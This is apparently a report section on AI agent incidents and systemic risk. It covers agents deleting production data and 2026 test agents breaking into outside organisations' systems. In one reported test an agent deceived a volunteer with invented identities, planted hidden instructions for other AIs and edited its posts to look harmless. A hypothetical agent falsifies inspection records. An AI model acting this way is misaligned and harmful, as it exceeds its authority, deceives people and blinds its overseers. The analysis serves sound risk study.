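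Knight could have caught the fault before the market opened. From 8:01 that morning until the open at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the old function. This gave Knight a warning period about twice as long as the failure itself, but it hadn't designed the messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

Senior staff noticed the positions piling up as soon as the market opened, but they had trouble containing the trading failure. The positions were going into an account that held trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly work out where the new ones came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that would block further orders. Knight also had no procedure that told technicians when to disconnect a faulty system. They tried to repair the router while it was still trading,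 and at one point removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which turned on the old function on those servers too.

Knight later paid $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013). On Apollo Research's logarithmic scale, a $460 million loss scores 59, a "deviation", which is the mildest of the three degrees. On the scale that the 272 experts used, it is level 4 out of 5, "severe". The second label seems more accurate for a firm that lost this much before mid-morning.

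An agent with market access could fail in the same way and bring new problems. Knight's router could only send orders, whereas the PocketOS agent found and used a token meant for a different job, and so damaged a system that had no part in its task. Outsiders can also steer an agent with text, which would have had no effect on the router. Engineers could trace Knight's failure to code missing from one server, but an agent's failure could be harder to diagnose because a model may respond differently to the same input the next time. Abdelwahab argues that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going and can make things worse while trying to fix it. That may be true, but the problem isn't specific to AI, since Knight's technicians also made the damage worse during their attempted repair.

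An agent acts more slowly than an ordinary program, which makes it less dangerous in that respect. A model usually needs seconds to generate each step, so it couldn't place millions of orders one by one, but it could write or start a program that places them.

### How common such incidents are

The most detailed recent count is *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study by Cyera, which sells data-security software. Halamish and Tokarev verified 344 AI incidents as relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, by their count, an autonomous AI system did harm in a company's live systems with no attacker involved. They started from 7,246 public reports of AI incidents between September 2023 and May 2026, taken from the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, the security press and online discussions. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group the reports, then reviewed the results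 by hand.

The most common severe failure was deletion, which accounted for 65 of the 137 cases classed as real-world damage. Almost all involved a coding agent that could run destructive commands without having to ask first. In one case, an agent deleted large parts of a Windows system drive after being left unattended for about 40 minutes.

The figures are inconsistent. The three main categories add up to 218 incidents, not 188, and Halamish and Tokarev don't explain whether they counted some twice. The text has 65 deletions and 19 cases of financial harm, but the chart has 69 and 10. Some examples also hardly look like damage by an agent. The exposure of 3.7 million customer records at Sears, a retailer, for example, seems to have come from a badly configured database behind a chatbot. The finding about deletions probably still holds, because it rests on many similar cases. The exact totals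 don't deserve much weight, particularly because they come from a firm that sells the kind of controls it recommends.

Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, followed by a jump from December. They attribute the rise to companies giving agents more freedom, not to changes in the models. This is plausible, but companies were also running more agents, and journalists were probably more interested in them. A count of incidents without a count of agents can't show whether the average agent became more dangerous.

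The count also has no separate figure for prompt injection or stolen credentials, because Halamish and Tokarev don't break down the other 156 verified incidents. Public trackers don't help much. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* links prompt injection to actual data breaches, but it names no victim, and an AI system wrote the summary. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), also AI-generated, lists "significant data loss" even though Railway had restored the data the day before the entry's date. The non-profit AI Incident Database does mention the recovery in its entry, listed under *Railway API*. Neither the OECD nor the database sells security products, but both depend heavily on press coverage.

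Many incidents never become public. One Railway customer (johanstivenrengifo, in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*) wrote on the company's help forum that Railway's own agent, when asked to look into a connection error, had deleted a database and a disk with about 400 MB of backups. Nobody replied, and the customer marked the thread as solved. The claim may not be accurate. A small company that loses data has little reason to tell anyone except its supplier, and a large company's lawyers may advise against disclosing the loss.

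Silent errors are the biggest gap in the evidence. Halamish and Tokarev list 23 cases of hidden damage, such as invented records that passed for real ones and fake test results that concealed broken code. They accept that their collection favours dramatic incidents and almost certainly undercounts failures that leave no trace. Survey figures on agents in banks and hospitals mostly measure how many organisations use them, rather than how often they do damage. Accidents with agents that staff set up without IT approval are especially unlikely to be counted.

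Public evidence shows that destructive errors by coding agents are a recurring problem, but it doesn't support an estimate of how often they happen per agent or per organisation. The evidence on the two kinds of attack is even weaker.

### Worst observed harm and plausible worst harm

The worst documented harm in these agent cases is disruption lasting a day or two. PocketOS's customers worked through a weekend with records missing. Halamish and Tokarev cite a report that an internal agent at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other organisations, deleted and recreated part of a live environment while troubleshooting, causing an outage of roughly 13 hours. They give no cost for the outage and mention no injuries.

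Much worse outcomes are plausible, but this is an inference from what agents' permissions would allow. At Knight Capital, software with valid access lost hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour. A trading or payments agent could do the same if its limits, like Knight's, didn't block anything automatically. Few agents seem to have that kind of access so far, judging by the Bank of England's survey of UK firms.

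In healthcare, if an agent deleted the live records of a group of hospitals and no separate backup existed, staff could switch to paper within hours. But they would no longer have records of patients' allergies, doses and test results, and some patients could die. This could happen only if the agent had access to delete live data, the system carried out the deletion immediately, and the backups failed. PocketOS met the first two conditions and, for two days, appeared to have met the third.

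The worst defence scenario requires a longer series of failures. Jake Williams, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, told WIRED that code could behave normally on the Pentagon's unclassified network and then do something malicious on a classified one, The Vanguard USA reports. Developers often test tools on the unclassified network before moving them to the classified one. An attacker would have to gain control of the agent, insert the code and get it past any review before the move, and there is no evidence that anyone did. If someone succeeded, the code could keep copying secrets until somebody found it, and restoring from a backup would not undo the leak.

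## Agents acting outside their authority: harm that may go unnoticed for months

PocketOS discovered its agent's mistake within ten minutes because its customers' records had vanished. But an agent can also exceed its authority without disrupting its operator's own systems, and then the operator may not find out for weeks or months. In 2026, two leading AI developers and a government institute learned only afterwards that agents they were testing had acted against outsiders.

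An agent can pursue exactly the task its operator gave it and still act without authority, because only the owner of a system can decide who may enter it. An AI developer can authorise an agent to break into a practice network that the developer built, but it can't authorise a break-in at another company.

### Two definitions of loss of control

The most serious concern about such behaviour is loss of control, which the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines more broadly than the International AI Safety Report does. Under the Code, control is lost if people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, even if they lose only one of these abilities and only briefly. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) quote the full definition in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. It also lists possible origins such as deception,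 self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

The Safety Report's bar is still the higher one, but its wording has changed. The 2025 edition required that there be no clear path to regaining control, while the current edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". The new wording seems slightly wider, since it would include a case in which people knew how to regain control but would have to shut down half a country's data centres to do it.

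A case from July 2026 fits the Code's definition but not the Safety Report's. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing an agent on a cybersecurity exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the agent invented several online identities and used them to press a real volunteer to accept malicious code, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. On a literal reading of the Code, AISI had therefore lost the ability to direct the model reliably, although a strict reader could dispute this because AISI hadn't told the agent not to deceive people either. The case doesn't fit the Safety Report's definition because staff ended every run within an hour of the first alert, so regaining control was neither impossible nor very costly.

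Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the Safety Report, also chaired one of the working groups behind the Code's safety chapter, so the difference more likely reflects the documents' purposes than a split between rival camps. A developer looking for early signs of trouble needs a broad category, whereas Bengio and colleagues deliberately restrict their discussion to severe scenarios and treat today's misbehaving agents as a reliability problem.

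Neither definition was written specifically for organisations such as hospitals or banks. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Its definition refers to a model, not to the agent that an organisation builds around it. The Safety Report's discussion is mostly about AI systems that actively undermine control, not the slow loss of control that can follow when people delegate too much. Most incidents in critical organisations are probably better described as "deviation", the mildest of the three degrees that Stix and colleagues propose, than as loss of control in the Safety Report's sense.

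### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Bengio and colleagues argue that a severe loss of control would require three conditions at once:

- Capability: the system must be able to undermine human control. Relevant abilities include carrying out long plans, deceiving people, recognising when it is being tested, evading monitoring and copying itself to other machines.
- Propensity: the system must tend to use those abilities harmfully. A person could instruct it to, or it could be misaligned, meaning that its behaviour conflicts with what its developers or users intend.
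- Opportunity: people must deploy the system where it has, or can gain, the access it needs to cause harm. This depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the agent can reach and what its permissions allow.

An AI agent can be misaligned without malice. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at giving right answers. Similarly, an agent that a hospital rewarded for closing patient complaints could close them without resolving them, if that were easier.

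A hospital or bank that buys an agent can't do much about the model's capability, and it may know little about the model's propensities. It has far more influence over opportunity, because it chooses which systems the agent can reach. An AI developer influences all three, but it also creates unusual opportunities when it tests how well a model can attack computers.

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed only rudimentary forms of the relevant capabilities, mostly in laboratory experiments, and that agents could not yet operate autonomously long enough to cause a loss of control. The events of that summer have made part of this assessment look dated. The AISI agent combined planning, deception and attempts at persuasion against a real person over the open internet, though it was still far from resisting every attempt to stop it.

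### The cases of 2026 and their dates

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 agent actions from 9 to 13 July, according to Dubach (2026) in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The known harm was limited. Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the agents accessed five customer datasets that seem to relate to the tests they were taking, and that the only customer records they read were operational data about searches. Other customers' models and datasets were unaffected.

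Hugging Face caught the intrusion before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Willison (2026) reconstructs what happened next in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 19 July OpenAI found signs of an attack on its own infrastructure, and the next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials found in its investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

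Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the attack, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore doesn't cover the week in which OpenAI failed to recognise its own agents' work, which matters most for judging how long detection takes.

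OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reports that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The harm differed from case to case:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 took passwords and other credentials from a company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic considers this the most serious of the three.
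- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to reach more of that company's infrastructure.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application.

Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest, from April, had gone undetected for roughly 12 to 16 weeks. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. Their names are not public, and Irregular, the outside firm that helped to run the tests, was still investigating when Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) appeared. For now, the account of the damage comes mostly from Anthropic.

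| Case | First known action | Discovery | Notice to the affected body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 July | By 16 July (Hugging Face); 20 July (OpenAI) | 20 July, when Hugging Face already knew of the attack |
| Anthropic's three organisations | April | 23–24 July | 27 July; one organisation still not reached on 30 July |
| AISI's test | 25 July | 28 July | Before AISI published its account on 4 August |
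| Australian Medicare portal | June | August | September (government) |
| Google | May | Unclear; confirmed in September | Unclear |

The dates for Google and for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, are less certain than the others. They suggest that months passed before the news came out, but they don't establish what harm followed, if any.

In the better-documented cases, containment was much faster than detection. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and AISI needed about an hour, but the harm had already happened. A long delay also leaves stolen passwords usable, because a company that doesn't know of the theft has no reason to change them. No published account shows that anyone else used them, but the risk is one reason to measure how long the affected organisation takes to learn of the incident, as well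 as how long the operator takes.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

The AISI case is one of the few where the total number of runs is known. AISI ran its exercise 122 times with seven models on two simulated networks, and the agents had to find a way through each network to a protected piece of data. In 10 runs, an agent took actions on the live internet outside the scope of the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

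Besides pressing the volunteer, an agent sent people files and messages intended to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. It also planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to find. When someone publicly challenged its proposed code, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The volunteer refused the code, and a member of the public who distrusted it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, as Scientific American also reported, but says some actions had limited effects in contained circumstances. It adds that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

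AISI had deliberately made the conditions permissive. It allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and it switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the intended scope. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents behaved the same way when they had the instructions for solving the task properly.

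GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions, both in one of its 35 runs. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and the other five models took none in 44 runs. The 21% is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves, because the runs weren't independent. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, which left accounts and public messages that later agents found and used. Anthropic's review found unsanctioned actions in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The gap between these rates is probably due more to differences between the tests than between the models, and neither rate applies to an agent that processes insurance claims.

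AISI can't yet establish when the agent's reasoning treated its targets as real. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that AISI had only summaries of the model's reasoning, supplied by the developer, which may be less faithful than the original. Anthropic had full records of its own models' reasoning, and the models differed. In all four runs, Opus 4.7's reasoning eventually described the target as real, but the attack continued. Mythos 5's reasoning included a correct description of the danger of publishing the package, but later described the environment as a simulation. The research model stopped once its reasoning described the target as real.

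Anthropic sees a hint of progress here because the research model was its newest, though it warns that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison. The AISI results weaken that hint further, because Mythos 5 is newer than Opus 4.7 and took nearly all of the unsanctioned actions AISI found.

### Do tests count?

Lowenstein Sandler notes that none of the three incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI occurred in ordinary commercial use. Each took place in a test with reduced safeguards or unusually permissive conditions. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did, and OpenAI (2026) claims in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe. Anthropic also describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its prompt falsely told the models that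 they had no internet access and that everything they encountered was part of a simulation.

This is a good objection to using the cases to forecast harm in hospitals and banks. An agent that books appointments doesn't have instructions to break into computers, and its operator hasn't removed its filters to see what it can do. The companies' claims about their safeguards are plausible too, although each company is judging its own product.

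The fact that these cases began as tests is a much weaker objection to counting them as harm. Hugging Face and the three organisations in Anthropic's cases never agreed to take part in a test, and their systems were real. Testing dangerous capabilities is also part of an AI developer's normal business. Schneier compares the Hugging Face attack to the Morris Worm, another experiment that escaped the lab, which spread across the early internet in 1988. He asks why US prosecutors aren't treating OpenAI's case as computer crime. The comparison seems fair from the victims' point of view, since a company has to replace its stolen passwords whatever the intruder was meant to be doing.

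PocketOS also shows that agents can overstep during routine work, outside any test. The 2026 cases add evidence that an agent can enter other organisations' systems while pursuing a task, and that its operator may learn of it only after others have.

### Control as a loop

Safety engineers have long studied accidents in which no single part breaks. In one approach, they treat safety as a matter of control. They model accidents with STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) and use that model to find hazards through a procedure called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). Barrett and colleagues apply both to AI.

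The basic unit is a loop in which a controller, such as a manager, sends commands to a process, such as an AI agent at work. Sensors return information about what the process is doing, and the controller uses it to correct the next command. The controller also has a mental picture of how the process works, which engineers call the process model. If that picture is wrong, even a sensible controller can give a dangerous command.

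An STPA analysis has four steps. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. They draw the control loops. They then look for commands that could be unsafe, and finally they work out why someone might give such a command. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

- The controller doesn't give it when it is needed.
- The controller gives it when it shouldn't.
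- It comes at the wrong time.
- It lasts for too long or stops too soon.

Barrett and colleagues expect timing and duration to be especially troublesome with AI because an agent can act much faster than the person supervising it. But slow feedback can also make control fail when the agent isn't unusually fast. For example, a hypothetical electricity company uses an agent to schedule transformer inspections. The agent is allowed to postpone inspections, but only an engineer is supposed to mark them as done. The agent's goal is to keep any inspection from being overdue, and a software mistake allows it to edit the field that records completion.

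1. On 1 March the agent starts marking inspections as done when nobody has carried them out, at a rate of eight a day.
2. On 1 April the manager receives the monthly count of overdue inspections, which the software calculates from that same field. It has fallen to zero. The manager concludes that the agent works well and gives it a second district, and the false entries rise to 16 a day.
3. On 10 May a transformer that nobody has inspected fails and cuts off a clinic. The repair crew looks at the record, sees a recent inspection and puts the failure down to bad luck.
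4. On 1 June a quarterly audit compares the records with the crews' travel logs. The manager switches the agent off that afternoon.

Time to damage was 70 days and time to detection was 92. By June the company had missed 1,224 inspections, 248 in March and 976 in April and May. If its crews can do 40 extra inspections a day, they need 31 working days to catch up. A weekly comparison with the travel logs would have exposed the problem on 8 March, after 56 missed inspections and before the manager expanded the agent's work.

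Switching off the agent was the right decision, but it came at the wrong time. The expansion in April did more damage, and the manager ordered it because of the feedback. The monthly count was worse than useless because the agent could write to the record used to produce it. Lowenstein Sandler draws a similar lesson from the AISI agent that edited its own posts, and suggests that organisations keep independent logs that an agent can't alter.

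Anthropic's incidents fit the same pattern. The company was the controller, and its process model included a test environment with no internet access. In fact, the environment had internet access from at least April. The transcripts contained evidence of this, but nobody acted on it until July, so the command to stop came after the break-ins.

Control loops can also decay without anyone changing them. Barrett and colleagues warn that an organisation may take a long run without accidents as proof that its safeguards are adequate, or even unnecessary, when it has just been lucky. In a similar case, AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models, and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

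Barrett and colleagues worked out their method only for a simple loop with one human controller and one process containing AI, and they excluded interactions between several agents. Yet agents collaborated in the attack on Hugging Face, and some of AISI's agents used accounts that others had left behind. The researchers demonstrated the method on a hypothetical intelligence agency, and they don't claim that it finds every hazard or that it would work for an AI system far more capable than people. It seems most useful for asking who would find out that an agent had overstepped its authority, from what evidence, and how soon.

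### From a containable case to an irreversible one

Every well-documented case above was containable, even if nobody can undo the copying of data. An irreversible loss of control is a much larger claim. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, break the path to a permanent catastrophe into stages and argue that each needs its own evidence. Applied to an agent that starts out like those at Hugging Face, the path would look roughly like this:

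1. The agent's actions have serious effects in the real world.
2. The effects spread widely, either because the agent reaches many organisations or because other systems depend on the ones it damages.
3. People fail to stop the process. The agent might keep running on machines that its operator doesn't control, or people might depend on it so heavily that they won't switch it off.
4. The damage reaches the scale of a whole civilisation.
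5. People can't preserve or rebuild what they need to recover.

The 2026 cases are evidence of a mild version of the first stage and, to a small extent, of the second. Mythos 5's package reached 15 systems before the software registry's own security removed it. The cases offer no evidence of the later stages, because people could stop the agents once they noticed them. Anthropic reports that none of its models copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape, and AISI saw no attempt to break out of its isolated machines.

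Self-copying is probably the most important ability still missing for the third stage, since an operator can't shut down a program that runs on someone else's computers. Bengio and colleagues write that models can't reliably complete key steps, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power. In at least one laboratory study, though, a model copied to a new server what the researchers had presented as its own code and internal parameters. Bengio and colleagues' chart of these abilities shows results for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which are far behind the models in the July incidents, so it is little evidence of what current models can do.

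Experts disagree widely about whether the full path is plausible. Some think human extinction is a realistic possibility. Others think AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

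Incidents in 2026 weakened the case for relying on monitoring to catch agents acting outside their authority. OpenAI recognised its agents' attack only after the victim had disclosed it, Anthropic took months to recognise what its agents had done, and AISI's alert came from general network security rather than from anyone watching the test. Defenders of monitoring can fairly reply that these organisations lacked the right kind and are now building it, and that detection, though late, still came in time to stop the agents.

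The evidence on propensity is more ambiguous. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and AISI attributes the deception to persistence at an assigned task. Sceptics take this to mean that better instructions and tighter limits should prevent most of the trouble. But Sienicki and Sienicki argue that catastrophe doesn't require hostility, and an agent that deceives people to finish its task could also, in principle, evade a shutdown that would leave the task unfinished. The main disagreement is over whether future agents will do this outside a laboratory and whether they will be able to keep it up against people trying to stop them, and the July incidents don't settle either question.

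## Correlated failures: many organisations failing at once

The agents that broke into Hugging Face harmed one company while the rest of the industry kept working. In a correlated failure, several organisations fail at once and can't easily cover for each other, so ten failures in one afternoon can do far more harm than ten spread over a year. For example, a hospital that loses its records system can usually send patients to a nearby hospital, unless that one has lost the same system.

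### Common causes and cascades

Several organisations can fail at once from a common cause, such as a fault in a model, supplier or update they share. The fault affects each of them directly, even if they have no dealings with each other. Suppose six banks run fraud agents on the same model, and its developer releases a version that classes ordinary salary payments as suspicious. Each bank starts holding salaries as soon as it switches to the new version.

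In a cascade, one failure triggers the next, because the second system depends on the first or has to take over its work. If only one of the six banks had the faulty agent, some of its customers would miss rent payments, and a letting company that relied on that rent might then be unable to pay its staff.

A common cause, such as a fault in a shared product, spreads as fast as the product is distributed. An automatic update can reach every customer within minutes. But if the fault needs a trigger, it can go unnoticed in all their systems for months and then take effect everywhere on the same day. The speed of a cascade depends on how long each step takes. Computers redirect traffic in seconds, while the letting company's trouble would take days to develop because people handle each step. If agents took over those steps, people would have much less time to notice the problem and phone the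 bank.

Cascades caused by overload are also hard to predict because they have a threshold. A system can cope well with the first few failures and then collapse at the next. Imagine ten servers that can each handle 100 requests a second and share a load of 800. If one fails, the other nine take about 89 each. If two fail, the remaining eight take exactly 100 each. If a third fails, the load rises to about 114 for each of the remaining seven, and they all fail too.

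Engineers can stop a cascade by cutting the link between one failure and the next. When organisations fail from a common cause, there is no link to cut, so each one has to remove the fault from its own systems.

### The arithmetic of a common cause

Take twenty organisations that each have a 1% chance of failing in any month. If their failures are independent, the chance that exactly ten fail in the same month is the number of ways to choose ten organisations from twenty, times the chance that those ten fail and the others don't:

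184,756 × 0.01¹⁰ × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵

The probability remains about 2 in 10¹⁵ when we include the cases in which eleven or more fail. At that rate, the twenty would have such a month about once every 50 trillion years.

Now suppose that one tenth of each organisation's risk comes from a shared cause that hits all twenty. The shared event has a 0.1% chance each month, and each organisation keeps a separate risk of 0.9%. The chance that ten or more fail together is now about 1 in 1,000 a month, or about once in 83 years. The expected number of failures is still 0.2 a month (20 × 0.001 + 20 × 0.009, compared with 20 × 0.01 before).

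An organisation can't tell these two situations apart from its own record, because either way it fails about once in eight years. Pooling the records of all twenty organisations doesn't help much, because there is a 94% chance that the shared event never happens over five years, in which case they would see only the usual scattered failures.

The shared event doesn't have to hit every organisation to produce this result. If it hit each one with a probability of one half and happened twice as often, the chance of ten or more failures would be slightly above 1 in 1,000. But if it hit each with a probability of one fifth and happened five times as often, the chance of ten or more failures would drop to around 1 in 60,000. Each organisation's total risk is 1% throughout, so the chance of many failing at once depends heavily on how far a single fault can reach.

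The 1% and the one tenth are assumptions, and none of the surveys of AI agents described so far measures either. The calculation shows only that a small shared fraction can account for most of the risk of mass failure.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

A bank might try to avoid sharing a cause of failure with its competitors by choosing a different model. This helps only if the models go wrong on different cases.

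*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on the questions behind two public leaderboards, and a smaller set of models on matching CVs to jobs. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, made more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

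Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so they used a measure that corrects for this. They still found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model used as a judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it. If an organisation has a second model check its agent's work, that model may therefore miss the agent's mistakes or score the work too highly.

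The 60% is the rate of agreement on questions that both models got wrong, not the share of all their errors that models have in common. Some of that agreement may come from wrong answer keys, which make two correct models look as if they made the same mistake. The models are also old now, and answering exam questions is very different from an agent's work with tools and live records. The figure therefore can't be used in the calculation for the twenty organisations, but it does make it hard to assume that agents from different developers would fail independently.

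Shared errors in judgement can also last much longer than a crash, because organisations can't detect them by comparing their results with each other's. If a bank's agent wrongly refuses a certain kind of small business, the bank may find out when competitors lend to those businesses and do well. If the competitors' agents refuse the same applicants, the bank's figures look normal. The harm also falls repeatedly on the same people, who have nowhere else to apply.

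### How concentrated the suppliers are

The best numbers again come from British finance. In the 2024 edition of the Bank of England and FCA's survey, the three most commonly named cloud providers accounted for 73% of all mentions of cloud providers, and the top three model providers for 44% of mentions in their category. Counting mentions doesn't measure how much work depends on each supplier, and the survey predates most agents.

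Two different models may also depend on the same cloud provider. An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025 lasted 15 hours and took ChatGPT offline along with many other services, according to Financial Express' *Amazon's AI tool took independent actions, triggered multiple AWS outages, says report*. A hospital whose main and backup agents come from different developers could lose both if the developers rent computers in the same place, and the hospital might not know that they do.

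A reasonable argument for concentration is that a large supplier may be more reliable. Suppose all twenty organisations moved to one supplier that failed half as often, with a 0.5% chance of failure each month. The expected number of organisations failing would fall from 0.2 to 0.1 a month, but all twenty would now fail together, about once every 17 years. That could be acceptable for twenty online shops, since most customers can wait a day, but it looks much worse for twenty hospitals in the same region.

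### Cascades between agents

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), an Australian government report, is the most thorough treatment of failures between agents. It sorts agents by who governs them. One organisation may run all the agents, several organisations may connect theirs on a platform with agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet, where no common authority exists. Any single organisation is less able to stop a failure in the second case than in the first, and least able in the third.

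Reid and colleagues give several reasons why groups of agents fail differently from groups of employees. An organisation can start many copies of one agent, and every copy shares any flaw in the design, whereas employees tend to make different mistakes. A failure can spread between agents faster than a person can intervene, and agents overwhelm approval processes built for human speed. Some failures also arise from the way agents respond to each other, even though no single agent is faulty.

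In an invented example, twelve hospitals each use 100 bags of saline a day and buy them from one distributor, which has 6,000 bags in stock. The hospitals' ordering agents and the distributor's stock agent run on the same platform. Each ordering agent may buy up to ten days' supply without approval.

1. At 9:00 the distributor's agent misreads a note about one late pallet and posts a warning of a possible shortage.
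2. At 9:02 the agents at four hospitals respond to the warning by ordering 1,000 bags each. The distributor has 2,000 left.
3. At 9:03 the distributor's agent correctly reports that stock is very low. The other eight hospitals' agents now order 1,000 bags each.
4. At 9:04 the first two of those orders empty the warehouse. Six hospitals have ten days' supply on the way and six have none.
5. At 10:00 a pharmacist at one of those six sees the rejected order and starts making phone calls.

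The only error was the first message, in which an agent wrongly announced a shortage. Every later action was within the agents' permissions and reasonable given the information available, yet the shortage became real within four minutes. Human buyers also hoard, but they would probably have taken a day or two, and one of them might have rung the distributor to check. Investigators would need logs from thirteen organisations to work out what happened. The damage is reversible if the hospitals with plenty agree to share, but people would have to negotiate this, and a hospital may run out before they agree.

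If all twelve hospitals had bought the same ordering agent with the same default settings, they would probably have reacted even more uniformly, and this common cause would have strengthened the cascade. On 16 November 2026, Michael Barr, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, described a similar danger in banking. *Bessent Downplays Bank Outage Fears* (Phillips, 2026) quotes his remarks that customers' agents could detect signs of trouble at a bank and move deposits at once, producing runs that "unfold in minutes". Such a run can happen without any technical fault if many agents respond to the same signal in the same way.

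Both examples are still hypothetical. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in several industries and found that, as of mid-2026, few had deliberately connected agents to each other. The main exceptions were coding agents that start helpers for sub-tasks. Office agents may also affect each other by editing the same documents or calendars. Where customer-service systems combine several agents, one usually hands the case to the next and stops, so a spiral like the one in the saline example is unlikely. The sample was small and selective, but the finding suggests that common causes are a more immediate danger than interactions between agents.

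### CrowdStrike: 8.5 million computers without an AI agent

A conventional software update has already caused many organisations to fail at once. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on its customers' computers, sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, according to ABC News' *CrowdStrike executive apologizes to Congress for July global tech outage*. Flights stopped, broadcasters went off air, and hospitals and banks lost systems. Emergency call centres also went down, as Menn reports in *Congress grills CrowdStrike about multibillion-dollar July outage*.

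CrowdStrike's software runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system that controls nearly everything else on the machine. Security programs need this access to start before an intruder can switch them off, but it also lets a mistake in one of them crash the whole computer. Menn reports that CrowdStrike later admitted it hadn't followed the established practice of testing changes on a wide range of devices and releasing them to a small group of customers first.

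The airlines and hospitals failed at the same time because they had all installed the same product, not because one failure caused another. The damage was quick and obvious, but most of the harm came from the slow recovery, because for the first day someone had to talk each user through a repair specific to their machine. If each repair took 15 minutes, fixing 8.5 million machines would take about 2.1 million hours of work.

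Menn gives an estimated cost of $5.4 billion for the CrowdStrike failure. This scores 66 on Apollo Research's scale, above the threshold of 62 that separates a "deviation" from the middle degree of severity. None of the failures of individual organisations described earlier, including Knight Capital's, reached that threshold. CrowdStrike's did because one supplier's mistake disrupted thousands of organisations on the same morning. The faulty file was a rapid update meant to counter new threats, so the company was accepting less testing in order to provide protection sooner. In November 2026 many organisations faced the same trade-off at once.

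### The outages of November 2026

Between Thursday 12 and Tuesday 17 November 2026, serious technical failures hit American organisations on every weekday.

| Organisation | Start | Length | What people lost | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12 November, 16:20 UTC | 23 hours 50 minutes | Outlook email, Teams and related services worldwide | Dormant software bug, extra traffic and reduced capacity |
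| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 13 November, about 3:30 pm Eastern | About 4 hours 45 minutes | All normal departures in the US | Faulty router installation |
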